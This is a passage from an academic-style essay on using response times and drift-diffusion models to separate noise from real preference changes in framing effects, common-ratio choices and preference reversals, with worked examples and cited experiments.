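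Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Benkert and colleagues cite one study in which journal editors took longer over papers whose quality made the decision close, and another in which the time eBay sellers took to answer an offer depended on how they valued it.

### Drift and starting point

The drift-diffusion model represents accumulated noisy evidence as a point that moves up and down between boundaries at 0 and 1. The person chooses x if the point reaches 1 and y if it reaches 0. The point's average movement per unit of time is the drift, which is positive if the evidence favours x and negative if it favours y.

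Alós-Ferrer and colleagues link this model to preferences by assuming that the drift favours the option with the higher utility. Their proof that the criterion always identifies that option also assumes that the point starts midway between the boundaries. A frame could violate this second assumption. For example, a preset answer might make someone lean towards x before considering either option, so that the point starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5. A frame could instead change the drift, perhaps by making one option look better the whole time the person is thinking.

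Suppose that the point starts at z = 0.6, its random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and the drift μ is −0.1. The evidence slightly favours y. The probability of choosing x is

(1 − exp(−2μz)) / (1 − exp(−2μ)) = (exp(0.12) − 1) / (exp(0.2) − 1) ≈ 0.576.

The head start outweighs the drift, so the person chooses x about 58% of the time. Choices of x are also faster. If one unit of time is ten seconds, they take 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for choices of y.

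| Response time | Chosen x by the end of this period | Chosen y by the end of this period | Share choosing x among choices in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 19.8% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 1–2 seconds | 35.6% | 18.9% | 55% |
| 2–4 seconds | 49.5% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Over 4 seconds | 57.6% | 42.4% | 48% |

Option x is ahead at every time, so it meets the response-time criterion, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the person prefers it. The mistake arises because the point needs to move only 0.4 to reach the boundary for x but 0.6 for y, so a fast choice of x takes less evidence than an equally fast choice of y.

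If two frames shift the starting point in opposite directions, each option can meet the criterion under the frame that favours it. With a start of 0.4 and the same drift of −0.1, the person chooses y 62% of the time, and y meets the criterion. The analyst would conclude that the frames changed the mean utility difference, even though the drift was the same under both.

### What the slowest choices reveal

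The last column of the table exposes the mistake. Most choices that take more than about 2.2 seconds go to y. The longer the point has been moving, the less its position depends on where it started, so slow choices mainly reflect the drift. As response times get longer, the share choosing x approaches

exp(−0.1) / (1 + exp(−0.1)) ≈ 47.5%.

This is exactly the share that would choose x overall if the point started midway. But a frame that changes only the drift affects fast and slow choices equally. With a midway start and a drift of +0.3, the person would choose x about 57% of the time at every speed. So if a majority for x shrinks and then reverses as choices get slower, an analyst has reason to suspect a shifted starting point.

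Detecting the reversal takes a lot of data when the drift is weak. In the example, only 17% of choices take more than four seconds. The analyst would need about 1,600 of these slow choices for the gap between 47.5% and 50% to equal two standard errors, which means more than 9,000 choices altogether. A stronger drift makes the reversal easier to detect. With a drift of −0.4, a bare majority of all choices would still go to x, but about 60% of the slowest choices would go to y. Real data also contain choices that are slow for reasons other than close options, such as distraction.

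Konovalov and Krajbich found that very slow choices occurred almost only near indifference, while fast ones occurred at any distance from it. When they estimated people's tastes from only the 10% of questions that each person answered most slowly, the results had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on choices. The response-time criterion, by contrast, can depend on a handful of very fast choices.

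A shifted starting point also complicates the evidence from slow errors. As Konovalov and Krajbich note, people who start closer to the kind of option they usually prefer, such as risky ones, will take longer to choose against that preference. Their errors could then be slow because they started further from the mistaken option, rather than because that option was only slightly ahead. The criterion would not mislead in that case, since the head start favors the option they prefer, but it could mislead when a frame gives a head start to the option a person likes less.

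### Framing under a time limit

Time limits may help separate the two effects. People in a hurry usually settle for less evidence, which the model represents as closer boundaries. A head start then matters more and the drift matters less. In the example with a start of 0.6, halving the distance between the boundaries while keeping the start 0.1 above the midpoint raises the share choosing x from 58% to 69%. If x's majority came from a drift of +0.3 instead, the same change would reduce it from 57% to 54%.

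Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, tested how a time limit changes a framing effect. In one of their experiments, 195 students received an imaginary sum such as $78 and chose between a sure option and a gamble. The sure option was worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58". The gamble looked the same under both frames and offered a 26% chance of keeping the whole $78, worth about $20 on average. Students had one second to choose in some questions and unlimited time in others.

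| | Chose the gamble with unlimited time | Chose the gamble within one second |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" wording | 40% | 31% |
| "Lose" wording | 59% | 65% |

The gap between the frames grew from 19 to 34 percentage points. A shifted starting point would produce this result, although Guo and colleagues did not fit a drift-diffusion model to these choices. They attribute the result to a fast, emotional system of thinking that responds to the frame and a slower, more analytical one that can correct it.

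The two conditions differed in more than time. Students under the time limit saw the instruction "Respond quickly". The others all learned after each choice what they had earned, and most of them saw the instruction "Maximize your money". In an earlier study by Svenson and Benson, by contrast, a limit of 40 seconds made framing effects smaller in lotteries and the disease problem. Those participants had far longer to read and think, so the two results may concern different stages of a decision. If framing effects sometimes grow as people think, we can't assume that slow choices are always free of them.

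Fitting the model to choices and response times together should help, but the answer depends on which parts of the model may vary. The online supplement to *Reducing Modest Risks* reports fits for choices about whether to take a risk-reducing option. Describing that option explicitly or implicitly had almost no effect on the estimated drift, while time pressure substantially increased the drift towards it. These fits kept the starting point and the boundaries the same in both conditions. If a frame had shifted the starting point, or time pressure had brought the boundaries closer together, the model could have represented this only as a change in drift.

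### What people look at before they choose

A time limit can also prevent people from looking at both options. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) repeated Guo and colleagues' experiment while tracking eye movements.

| | Chose the gamble | Looked at the gamble first |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" wording, unlimited time | 52% | 42% |
| "Keep" wording, one second | 34% | 32% |
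| "Lose" wording, unlimited time | 64% | 58% |
| "Lose" wording, one second | 64% | 60% |

With unlimited time, people mostly chose the gamble under both frames. The majority choice reversed only under the time limit, entirely because people chose the sure option more often under the "Keep" wording. They also looked at it first more often. Each option appeared as a pie chart, with money kept and money lost in different shades of grey, and Roberts and colleagues think people noticed the shade of a sure gain in their peripheral vision.

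Under the time limit, people looked at only one option before choosing in 54% of cases, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time. When they looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it. When they had unlimited time and looked at both options, the order in which they saw them did not affect their choice.

These one-look choices are a serious problem for the chronometric function. Someone who has barely seen the gamble can't have judged the sure option to be much better. Yet such choices are likely to be among the fastest, and under the "Keep" wording they tend to favour the sure option. They could therefore help the sure option meet the response-time criterion for reasons unrelated to how much better people think it is. Even with unlimited time, one choice in eight or nine was of this kind, enough to affect the early part of the comparison.

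Roberts and colleagues also found that under the time limit, people were less likely to look at the other option if the one they saw first had a high expected value, except when the first option was a sure loss, whose expected value made no difference. This suggests that they were taking the first option if it was good enough, as in the satisficing model. The speed of such a choice depends on how good the first option is, not on the difference between the two. A person could quickly take an attractive sure payment and never discover that the gamble was better.

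Attention can also affect choices when people do look at both options. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, the option a person is not looking at counts for only part of its value, so the drift changes as their gaze moves. Suppose that the unattended option counts for half its value, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 1.1. If the person looks at the sure option 60% of the time, the average drift towards it is

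0.6 × (1 − 0.55) − 0.4 × (1.1 − 0.5) = +0.03.

The evidence therefore favours the sure option, although the gamble is worth more. If the person divided their attention equally, the drift would be −0.075, which favours the gamble. The effect of an imbalance in attention that lasts throughout the decision need not fade in slow choices, unlike the effect of a shifted starting point.

In a talk on such experiments, *Attentional Foundations of Framing Effects*, Fehr reports that describing a sure option as a gain makes people look at it more, choose it more often and decide faster. A further experiment that directed people's attention supported the view that attention causes some of the change in choices. His estimates suggest that the gain frame also makes people discount the gamble more when they are not looking at it, and makes the value of each extra unit of money fall faster. In the model,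 all these changes act on the drift. Choices under the gain frame may be fast because the drift is strong, as assumed in the chronometric function, but part of that drift comes from the frame.

If a frame shifts only the starting point, slow choices can help to recover the preference. If it directs attention or changes how people value the options, it acts like a shift in the mean utility difference, which response times alone cannot correct. The time-pressure experiments do not show which mechanism is more important, because fast choices follow the frame both when people choose after one look and when the frame gives one option a head start.

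### Clicks, complexity and instinct

A default can make one option faster to choose simply because choosing it takes fewer actions. In the vaccination experiment, participants could submit the preset answer immediately but had to click on the other answer before submitting it. Benkert and colleagues normally measure response time up to the last click before submission. Here they used the time of submission instead, because people who accepted the default might not have clicked on anything before submitting.

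Suppose that x is the default in 100 choices. People choose x 55 times, taking 2 seconds each time, and y 45 times, taking 2.5 seconds, so x meets the criterion. If accepting the default saves one second of clicking, the choices of x would otherwise have taken 3 seconds. After 2.5 seconds y would have led by 45 choices to 0, and neither option would have met the criterion. If the default saves only 0.4 seconds, the choices of x would have taken 2.4 seconds, and x would still have met it. The analyst therefore has to know how much time the default saves.

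A choice can also be fast because the options are easy to compare. Amos Tversky gave the example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. Almost everyone can answer at once, though a dollar adds very little to the value of a trip. Choosing between Paris and Rome could take much longer, even for someone who would gain far more from one than the other. Similarly, a frame that makes it obvious that one lottery is better than another may speed up choices without making anyone care more about the difference. Pooling response times from two frames could then give too much weight to choices made under the simpler frame.

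Complexity can break the rule that larger utility differences produce faster choices. Benkert and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gonçalves, which finds that this can happen when people notice a problem's complexity and adjust to it before they start deciding. For example, someone might see at a glance that two insurance plans are hard to compare and quickly pick one, but spend several minutes on plans that look easier to compare. The fast choice would then be fast because the person gave up on comparing the plans, not because they strongly preferred one.

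People may also use different methods to answer the same question. Rubinstein distinguishes instinctive choices from contemplative ones and uses response times to help tell them apart. Under some frame, 30% of choices might be instinctive and all go to x within a second. The other 70% might be contemplative, with 60% of them going to y and the same spread of response times for both options. Overall, x would then get 58% of choices. It would also be ahead at every time, since its early lead of 30 percentage points would shrink only to 16. It would therefore meet the criterion, even though most people who thought about the question chose y.

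The data alone don't show that the contemplative choices are the right ones. An instinctive choice might reflect long experience with similar options, while someone who thinks for longer might be swayed by a misleading detail. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that one researcher may take a slow response as a sign of careful thought and another as a sign of indifference. An analyst who wants to use slow choices to correct a frame therefore needs evidence of what people do during the extra time.

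### Correcting for different speeds

Some of these problems have a partial remedy. If the data come from many people who choose once each, one can remove differences in personal speed by timing everyone on a baseline question, such as one about their age or marital status. Benkert and colleagues assume that a person's response time is

c(|D|) × η × ε,

where c is the chronometric function, η is the person's general slowness and ε is noise. The time for the baseline question is φ × η, where φ is a separate random term. Dividing the response time by the baseline time removes η.

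For example, suppose 60 people choose x after 4 seconds and 40 people choose y after 3 seconds. Option x fails the criterion because y is ahead after 3 seconds. But suppose those who chose x took 2 seconds to answer the baseline question and those who chose y took 1 second. Dividing by these baseline times gives adjusted times of 2 for x and 3 for y. Option x now meets the criterion because its supporters, though slower in general, answered this question faster relative to their baseline than y's supporters did.

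Dividing by baseline times does not remove the noise terms ε and φ, but Benkert and colleagues show that many tests remain valid if these terms are unrelated to people's preferences and general speed. Dividing also doesn't correct for anything that affects only the question of interest. If supporters of y find a frame more confusing than supporters of x do, they will answer more slowly even when their preferences are just as strong, and baseline times from a question about marital status won't correct for this. Baseline times also help little with one person's repeated choices, because that person's general speed affects choices of x and y alike.

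For unequal speeds within a frame, Benkert and colleagues adjust the criterion itself. Suppose a choice of x that takes t seconds reflects the same lead as a choice of y that takes m(t) seconds. With X(t) and Y(t) defined as before, option x then has to satisfy

X(t) ≥ Y(m(t)) for every t.

If the default saves people one second when they choose x, then m(t) = t + 1. This makes the test stricter for x, since more choices of y count against it at each point. If y has the speed advantage instead, m(t) is less than t and the test is easier for x to pass. An analyst who is unsure of the time difference can try several versions of m and draw a conclusion only if x passes the test under all of them.

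Choosing m is easier when the delay has a mechanical cause, such as an extra click. A researcher could estimate that delay by asking people simple questions with obvious answers and varying which answer is preset. A starting-point bias is harder to measure. In the drift-diffusion example, x passes the adjusted test and the analyst reaches the wrong conclusion, even if the analyst assumes that choices of y take twice as long as choices of x with the same lead.

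Allowing for a larger difference would make x fail the criterion, but it would never show that the person prefers y, because the adjusted criterion still requires the preferred option to receive at least half of all choices and y receives only 42%. When a head start has created the majority under a frame, this correction can at most prevent a false conclusion. To find out that the person prefers y, the analyst would need the slowest choices, a model of the starting point or choices made under another frame.

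## Whether reversals are noise or changes of preference

To apply the response-time criterion to one person, a researcher needs many repetitions of the same choice and the time each one took. Researchers rarely collect such data in framing experiments. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors have mainly applied the criterion to other choices that seem to conflict, and their results show how well it separates noise from preference.

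### How often the criterion gives an answer

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used data from John Clithero, who had people choose repeatedly between foods. When a person did not always pick the same food from a pair, one of the two foods met the criterion slightly over 60% of the time. In two sets of lottery choices, the figures were 57% and 77%. In a later experiment with 11 repetitions, an option met the criterion in 89% of cases, but in 42% of all cases the person chose the same lottery all 11 times, so that lottery met it automatically. In the remaining cases, the figure was about 82%.

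With so few repetitions, chance can easily produce a wrong answer. Suppose someone is exactly indifferent between x and y, and the noise is symmetric. Each of the person's 11 choices, listed from fastest to slowest, is then equally likely to be x or y, like a series of coin tosses. The probability that x never falls behind y in the running count is 462/2,048, or about 23%, and the same is true of y. So one option would meet the criterion 45% of the time, although the person prefers neither. With 101 choices, this would still happen 16% of the time.

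The criterion can also miss a real preference. If someone has a 70% chance of choosing x each time, however fast they choose, x will still fall behind at some point in 42% of samples of 11 choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times before testing them, which would change these figures somewhat. Even so, a result for one person is weak evidence unless the choices are very lopsided, and patterns across many people are more reliable.

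### Reversals that salience theory predicts

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, propose that people focus most on payoffs that stand out and overweight them. This can reverse a choice between two lotteries even if each lottery's prizes and probabilities stay the same. For example, a riskier lottery might offer a 20% chance of 21 francs and a safer one a 25% chance of 16 francs. Each lottery might have its own draw, or a single draw might decide both.

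| Riskier lottery pays | Safer lottery pays | Separate draws | Single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| 0 | 16 | 20% | 5% |
| 21 | 16 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 75% |

The riskier lottery pays 0.20 francs more on average in both columns. Now suppose that the most striking difference in payoffs counts in full, the next most striking counts for 70% and the third for 49%. With separate draws, 21 against 0 stands out most, and the riskier lottery's weighted advantage is

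0.15 × 21 − 0.7 × 0.20 × 16 + 0.49 × 0.05 × 5 ≈ +1.03.

With a single draw, 0 against 16 stands out most, and the advantage is

−0.05 × 16 + 0.7 × 0.20 × 5 = −0.10.

The person therefore takes the riskier lottery when the draws are separate and the safer one when a single draw decides both.

*Salience in Choice Under Risk* (Castillo and Vitaku, 2022) is the registration of an experiment on such reversals, with 300 planned participants in three equal groups. Participants choose between two lotteries shown as spinning wheels, and the researchers pay out one of 20 choices. The lotteries' payoffs are unrelated for one group and correlated for the other two, which differ only in whether the lotteries appear on one wheel or on separate wheels. The researchers also track eye movements. The registration contains no results.

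Comparing one wheel with separate wheels tests for a framing effect in the strict sense, because the lotteries and the correlation between them stay the same. Comparing correlated with uncorrelated payoffs is a less clear test, because someone who would regret missing a prize has a reason to care about the correlation, as with Savage's lottery tickets. A redrawn wheel may also split one prize into several segments, which could affect choices even if salience did not.

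Each participant sees only one kind of presentation, so the design can show a majority reversal between groups but not a change in one person's preference. To apply the criterion to individuals, each person would have to choose repeatedly under both presentations. If salience theory is right, the presentation changes the mean utility difference itself, as in the calculation above. With symmetric noise and enough repetitions, each lottery would then meet the criterion under the presentation that favours it.

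### Common-ratio and common-consequence choices

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 115 students in Zurich to choose between two lotteries in each of 18 pairs, 11 times per pair. At least two other choices came between repetitions of the same pair, and the researchers paid out one of each student's 198 choices.

One pair offered 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs. Dividing both chances by four gives a second pair, a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21 francs. This also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so someone who obeys expected utility theory must prefer the safer option in both pairs or the riskier one in both. The common-ratio effect is the tendency to prefer the certain 16 francs in the first pair but the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second.

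The common-consequence effect is the pattern in Allais's problem. For example, students chose between 17 francs for certain and a lottery with a 15% chance of 23 francs and an 80% chance of 17. Taking an 80% chance of 17 francs away from both options leaves a choice between a 20% chance of 17 and a 15% chance of 23.

These are different pairs of options rather than one pair under two frames, since a 25% chance of 16 francs is much worse than 16 francs for certain. Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game did test framing, because it presented the same prospects in two ways.

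The table covers students for whom the criterion gave an answer in both pairs.

| Effect and main prizes | Students | Preferred riskier option when the other was certain | Preferred riskier option when neither was certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, 16 or 21 | 94 | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| Common ratio, 19 or 27 | 95 | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Common ratio, 11 or 14 | 97 | 14.4% | 51.5% |
| Common consequence, 17 or 23 | 84 | 36.9% | 52.4% |
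| Common consequence, 26 or 31 | 90 | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Common consequence, 12 or 18 | 93 | 34.4% | 52.7% |

In the first row, 57 students preferred the riskier lottery in the scaled-down pair, but only 8 did when the alternative was certain, so at least 49 of the 115 students (43%) reversed their preference. The minimum is 44% in the second row and 31% in the third. The common-consequence effect was smaller and did not appear in the fifth row.

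The criterion also excluded some apparent reversals. One student preferred the sure payment and then chose the riskier lottery in 6 of 11 repetitions of the scaled-down pair. The student's majority choice had changed, but neither lottery in the scaled-down pair met the criterion, so the researchers did not count this as a change of preference.

Chance results from small samples are unlikely to explain the common-ratio findings. The criterion gave no answer in 14% of cases where neither option was certain. If all of these came from indifferent students, the coin-toss calculation implies that such students would also produce false findings for the riskier lottery in about 6% of cases, much less than the gaps of 37 to 54 percentage points in the common-ratio rows. The two common-consequence gaps are only 15 and 18 points, so false findings could account for a larger share of them.

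### The dispute over the common-ratio effect

McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) argue that noise could produce the common-ratio pattern even if everyone obeyed expected utility theory. Suppose a person prefers the sure payment by 3 units of utility, and the noise is evenly spread from −4 to 4. They choose the sure payment 87.5% of the time. In the scaled-down pair, their preference for the safer lottery is a quarter as strong, at 0.75 units, so if the noise is unchanged they choose it 59.4% of the time. If they make each choice once, they show the common-ratio pattern with probability 0.875 × 0.406, or about 36%, and the opposite pattern with probability 0.125 × 0.594, or about 7%. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a systematic preference.

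To avoid the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues compare people's money valuations instead of their choices. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure 16 francs and an 80% chance of X francs, expected utility theory implies that u(16) = 0.8u(X). Dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change the X that solves this equation. The person's valuations in the two cases should therefore differ only by noise, and if the noise is symmetric, each should be the larger one equally often. With such tests, they found little evidence of a common-ratio preference on average, though people differed a great deal.

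Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that earlier choice data did not settle whether reversals are noise or changes of preference. Their answer draws on repeated choices by the same people and does not require symmetric noise. They also question whether noise in valuations is symmetric, partly because the response-time criterion, which symmetric noise should always satisfy, failed in 10.5% to 43.3% of cases across four data sets.

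That last argument is weak. Symmetric noise guarantees that an option meets the criterion in unlimited data, but not in a small sample. The example of someone who chooses x 70% of the time shows that a failure rate of around 40% is possible with 11 repetitions, even if the noise is perfectly symmetric. The repeated choices are much stronger evidence, because a large share of students changed their preference in the same direction.

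Those results still concern choices, whereas McGranaghan and colleagues measured valuations. Both findings could be right if people weigh lotteries differently when choosing between them than when stating how much each is worth.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People often value lotteries differently when they choose between them than when they price them. In the standard experiment, participants choose between a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a moderate sum, and a $-bet, which offers a low chance of a large sum. They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In most experiments, people who choose the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet 40% to 80% of the time, while people who choose the $-bet put a higher price on the P-bet only 5% to 30% of the time.

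One experiment in *Preference Reversals*, by Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), comes close to testing a framing effect, although choosing and pricing are different tasks. In it, 141 participants priced 40 lotteries, chose from 20 pairs and then priced the lotteries again. For 74 participants, a computer drew two lotteries at random and played whichever one the participant had priced higher. Only the order of the prices mattered for these participants, so stating prices was another way of choosing between lotteries.

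Participants chose from each pair only once, which is too little data for the response-time criterion. The researchers instead used slow choices as a sign that two bets were close in value. In their model, each price equals the bet's utility plus a random error, and people tend to overprice the $-bet because its large prize influences the price they state. Random errors are more likely to reverse the order of two bets that are close in value, so choices that conflict with prices should be slow. Overpricing explains why the more common conflict is to price the $-bet higher but choose the other bet.

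Participants took longer to choose the P-bet when they priced the $-bet higher. This held under both payment schemes, for prices stated before or after the choices. Under the scheme that used only the order of prices, participants also took longer to choose the $-bet when they priced the P-bet higher, though the evidence was weaker for prices stated after the choices (p = 0.06). There was no significant difference under the other scheme.

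But these response times do not show which task distorts people's preferences. Let D be the P-bet's utility minus the $-bet's at the moment of choice. If people overprice the $-bet by K, the P-bet's price exceeds the $-bet's by D − K plus an error. Suppose instead that prices are unbiased and choosing adds K to the P-bet's utility. Without that distortion, the difference in utility is D − K, so the difference in price is again D − K plus an error. For any given D, the two explanations predict the same choice, response time and prices.

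A second experiment gives a better reason to doubt the prices. When participants ranked the lotteries with no mention of prices, the common kind of reversal became rare, although the choice task was the same. The remaining reversals still involved slower choices. Ranking and choosing could share a bias that pricing lacks, but the result shows that asking for a price affects how often the common reversal occurs.

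Participants in that treatment also chose much faster than others who faced the same choice task. Earlier tasks can therefore change response times even when the options and their presentation stay the same. A researcher who compares speeds across frames needs to keep the earlier tasks the same.

Salience theory suggests that people overprice a lottery because they see it alone, and that showing an alternative should reduce the overpricing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, tested this prediction in two preregistered experiments. They found a modest effect on valuations but none on the rate of reversals.

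If changes in presentation mostly sway people who are close to indifference, response times should help predict who will switch. Benkert and colleagues tested a version of this idea by using response times from before a treatment to predict which groups it would affect more. They expected larger effects in groups where more people were close to indifference, and were right in the overwhelming majority of comparisons between groups.

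### Choices that go in a circle

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply the criterion to people who choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. The question is again whether conflicting choices reflect noise or preference. As with common-ratio choices, the conflict is not a framing effect because the pairs of options differ.

A utility function cannot represent a circle of preferences, so they replace u(x) − u(y) with a more general strength of preference, V(x, y). The person chooses x if

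V(x, y) + ε > 0,

where ε averages zero. V(y, x) is always −V(x, y), but V(a, b), V(b, c) and V(c, a) can all be positive. When an option meets the response-time criterion, it reveals the sign of V for that pair.

This test is stricter than counting majorities. In the earlier example of a cycle produced by skewed noise, option x beat y by 1 in two-thirds of choices and lost by 2 in the rest. The fastest choices would therefore be for y, and x would fail the criterion.

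Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed two existing data sets of repeated lottery choices, one from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro and the other from Kalenscher and colleagues. They examined groups of lotteries for which the criterion revealed a preference in every pair needed to form a cycle. The revealed preferences were circular in 19% of these groups in one data set and 14% in the other.

The circular choices often arose from a series of small trade-offs. A person might prefer a 34% chance of $47 to a 30% chance of $50, a 38% chance of $44 to the 34% chance of $47, and a 42% chance of $41 to the 38% chance of $44. At each step, the person gives up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning. But when comparing the last lottery with the first, the person chooses the first because its prize is so much larger.

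Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these circles. This conclusion holds if the choice probabilities are known exactly and response times reflect strength of preference, as the model assumes. In small samples, chance can also create circles. With three options, there are eight possible sets of preferences between pairs, and two of them are circular, so random answers would produce circles 25% of the time. Chance circles should be less common than that because most people are not indifferent between every pair. But the reported circles often involve lotteries that are close in value, where errors are most likely. Comparing the two directions would be a useful check, because chance alone should not favour small steps towards safer lotteries over small steps towards riskier ones.

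### Separating error from preference by repetition

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued that many apparent circles reflect a mixture of changing preferences and errors. His true-and-error model separates the two without response times. It assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session but may change between sessions. On each question, the person makes a mistake with a probability e, which is below one half and can differ between questions. When someone answers a question twice in one session and gives different answers, exactly one answer must be a mistake. If mistakes are independent, this happens with probability

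2e(1 − e).

If 18% of people contradict themselves, for instance, e is 10%.

In the earlier noise example, the person chose the sure payment 87.5% of the time and the safer lottery in the scaled-down pair 59.4% of the time. If everyone were like this and answered each question twice, 22% of people would give different answers to the sure-payment question and 48% to the scaled-down one. The model would estimate error rates of 12.5% and 40.6% and, correctly, no reversals of preference. Two answers to each question are therefore enough to deal with the problem that McGranaghan and colleagues raised.

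Researchers could use the same method on a framing effect by showing people each frame twice in a session. If t is the share who truly prefer x under a frame, the share p who choose it is

p = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e, so t = (p − e)/(1 − 2e).

Suppose 60% choose x under frame f, where the error rate is 10%, and 40% choose it under frame g, where the error rate is 20%. The shares who actually prefer x are then 62.5% and 33.3%, so at least 29% of people prefer x under f and y under g. Having each person choose twice under each frame helps show how common this change is. Someone whose preference changes this way has a 52% chance of choosing x both times under f and y both times under g, compared with 3% for someone who prefers x under both frames.

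Because e is below one half, t is above one half whenever p is. Errors alone cannot produce a majority reversal in this model. Whenever a reversal is too large to be due to chance in sampling, the model implies that some people's preferences changed with the frame.

The response-time criterion can disagree with Birnbaum's true-and-error model. In the earlier two-frame example, one person chose x 60% of the time under f and 40% under g, but had the same mean utility difference in favour of x under both. Birnbaum's model would treat this as a preference for x under f and for y under g, with an error rate of 40% in each case. The criterion would detect a preference for x under f and none under g. The results differ because the model equates a person's preference with the option they choose more often, while the criterion is meant to identify the option with the higher mean utility.

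Birnbaum's method also depends on why people repeat or change their answers. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimated error rate will be too low. If they vary their answers on purpose, the model will wrongly count some of those answers as mistakes. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) again found persistent variation when people faced the same lotteries repeatedly, and neither difficulty nor mental load explained it. People varied their choices more systematically when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted. That would fit people deliberately mixing their choices because they see good reasons for both options.

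### When both preferences are real

Evidence that common-ratio choices and circular choices reflect real preferences is evidence against a theory of choice, but it doesn't require anyone to decide which of the choices to trust. For example, someone can prefer a sure 16 francs to an 80% chance of 21, and also prefer a 20% chance of 21 to a 25% chance of 16, without ranking the same two lotteries both ways.

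Both frames present the same options, so if a person really favours x under one and y under the other, the two frames do not reflect a single ranking. "Really" here means only that noise around a fixed mean does not explain the choices. A person can really favour y because of a misleading badge, even if they would stop favouring it once they learned what the badge meant.

To favour one frame in such a conflict between frames, an analyst needs evidence about how the frames work, such as a test showing that people overlook a drawback under one of them. Collecting more choices under the same two frames, or identifying the less noisy frame, can't resolve the conflict. If neither frame hides or distorts anything, the person may have formed a different preference under each, and there may be no right frame.

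Whether a reversal is noise or a change of preference can differ from person to person. Suppose the students' choices between prizes of 16 and 21 francs had come from two frames of the same choice. Of the 94 students with an answer in both, at most 45 would have had the same preference under both frames, and a researcher could try to give those students what they preferred. For the other 49 or more, neither the choices nor the response times would give a reason to use one frame over the other.

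## Whether the undistorted choice share can be recovered from two biased frames

It may be possible to estimate how a population would choose without a distorting frame even when each person's preference can't be determined. Under Goldin and Reck's four assumptions, the share who prefer x lies between the shares who choose x in the two frames. But when the majority choice reverses between frames, that range always includes one half. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert and colleagues use response times to find a single share within the range.

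### The indifferent person's response time

Suppose frame f favours x, frame g favours y, and a share s of the population truly prefers x. Benkert and colleagues assume that a truly indifferent person would judge x better by some amount z under f, and y better by the same amount under g. The analyst doesn't need to know z.

The frames may change other people's utilities by different amounts, as long as the share of people on each side of the indifferent person stays the same. If D is the utility of x minus that of y, the full assumption is

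P_f(D > z) = s = P_g(D > −z).

In the simplest case, f adds z to everyone's D and g subtracts z from it.

Since the favoured option leads by z under either frame, the indifferent person takes the same time, t*, to choose x under f as to choose y under g. People who truly prefer x see it ahead by more than z under f, so they choose it before t*. The frame also sways some people who prefer y, but x's lead is smaller for them and they take longer than t*. The share who have chosen x under f by t* is therefore s. By the same reasoning, the share who have chosen y under g by t* is 1 − s. Adding the two gives

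X_f(t*) + Y_g(t*) = 1,

where X_f(t) is the share who have chosen x under f by time t, and Y_g(t) is the share who have chosen y under g by then. The analyst looks for the time at which these shares add up to 100% and reads off X_f.

In the privacy example, 65% of customers share their data under opt-out and 60% refuse under opt-in. Suppose that 100 customers see each policy and answer at these speeds:

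| By | Shared under opt-out | Refused under opt-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| 6 seconds | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| 8 seconds | 62 | 50 | 112 |
| No limit | 65 | 60 | 125 |

The total reaches 100 after six seconds, so an estimated 58% of customers prefer to share their data. The 7 who took longer than six seconds to share under opt-out really prefer privacy, and the 18 who took longer than that to refuse under opt-in really prefer sharing. These add up to 25, the number of customers in every 100 whose choice depends on the policy. If 46 customers had shared under opt-out and 54 had refused under opt-in within six seconds, with the same final choices, the estimate would be 46%, and the majority would prefer privacy.

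The estimate is at most 65%, because it counts only some of the customers who share under opt-out. It is at least 40%, because the customers it counts as preferring privacy are all among the 60% who refuse under opt-in. In general, s lies between p_g(x, y) and p_f(x, y). A solution always exists if f raises the share choosing x, since the total then climbs from zero to at least one. If nobody answers for a while after the total reaches one, more than one time solves the equation, but every solution gives the same s.

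This method does not require symmetric noise or a formula for the chronometric function. It also works when accepting the default saves clicks, which can make the response-time criterion give the wrong answer. The equation uses response times only from choices that follow the frame, so the saved clicks do not bias the result if they save the same amount of time under both defaults.

For one person who chooses repeatedly, s is how often they would choose x without either frame. Inferring from s which option has the higher mean utility requires a further assumption, such as symmetric noise.

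### Three predictions for the vaccination experiment

Testing the method requires a group whose choices neither frame has distorted. The vaccination experiment in Serra-Garcia and Szech (2023), *Incentives and Defaults Can Increase COVID-19 Vaccine Intentions and Test Demand*, may provide one. The participants were Americans recruited online between December 2020 and February 2021, when few people could get a vaccine. They earned a dollar for a study of about five minutes, and their answers about vaccination were statements of intention with no consequences.

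Benkert and colleagues used the first wave of about 600 people, who answered without being offered payment to get vaccinated. They divided each person's time on the vaccine question by their time on the rest of the study, to adjust for differences in general speed. They then used the two default groups to predict how many people in the third group, which saw no preset answer, would choose to stay unvaccinated.

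| | Share staying unvaccinated | Distance from the no-default group |
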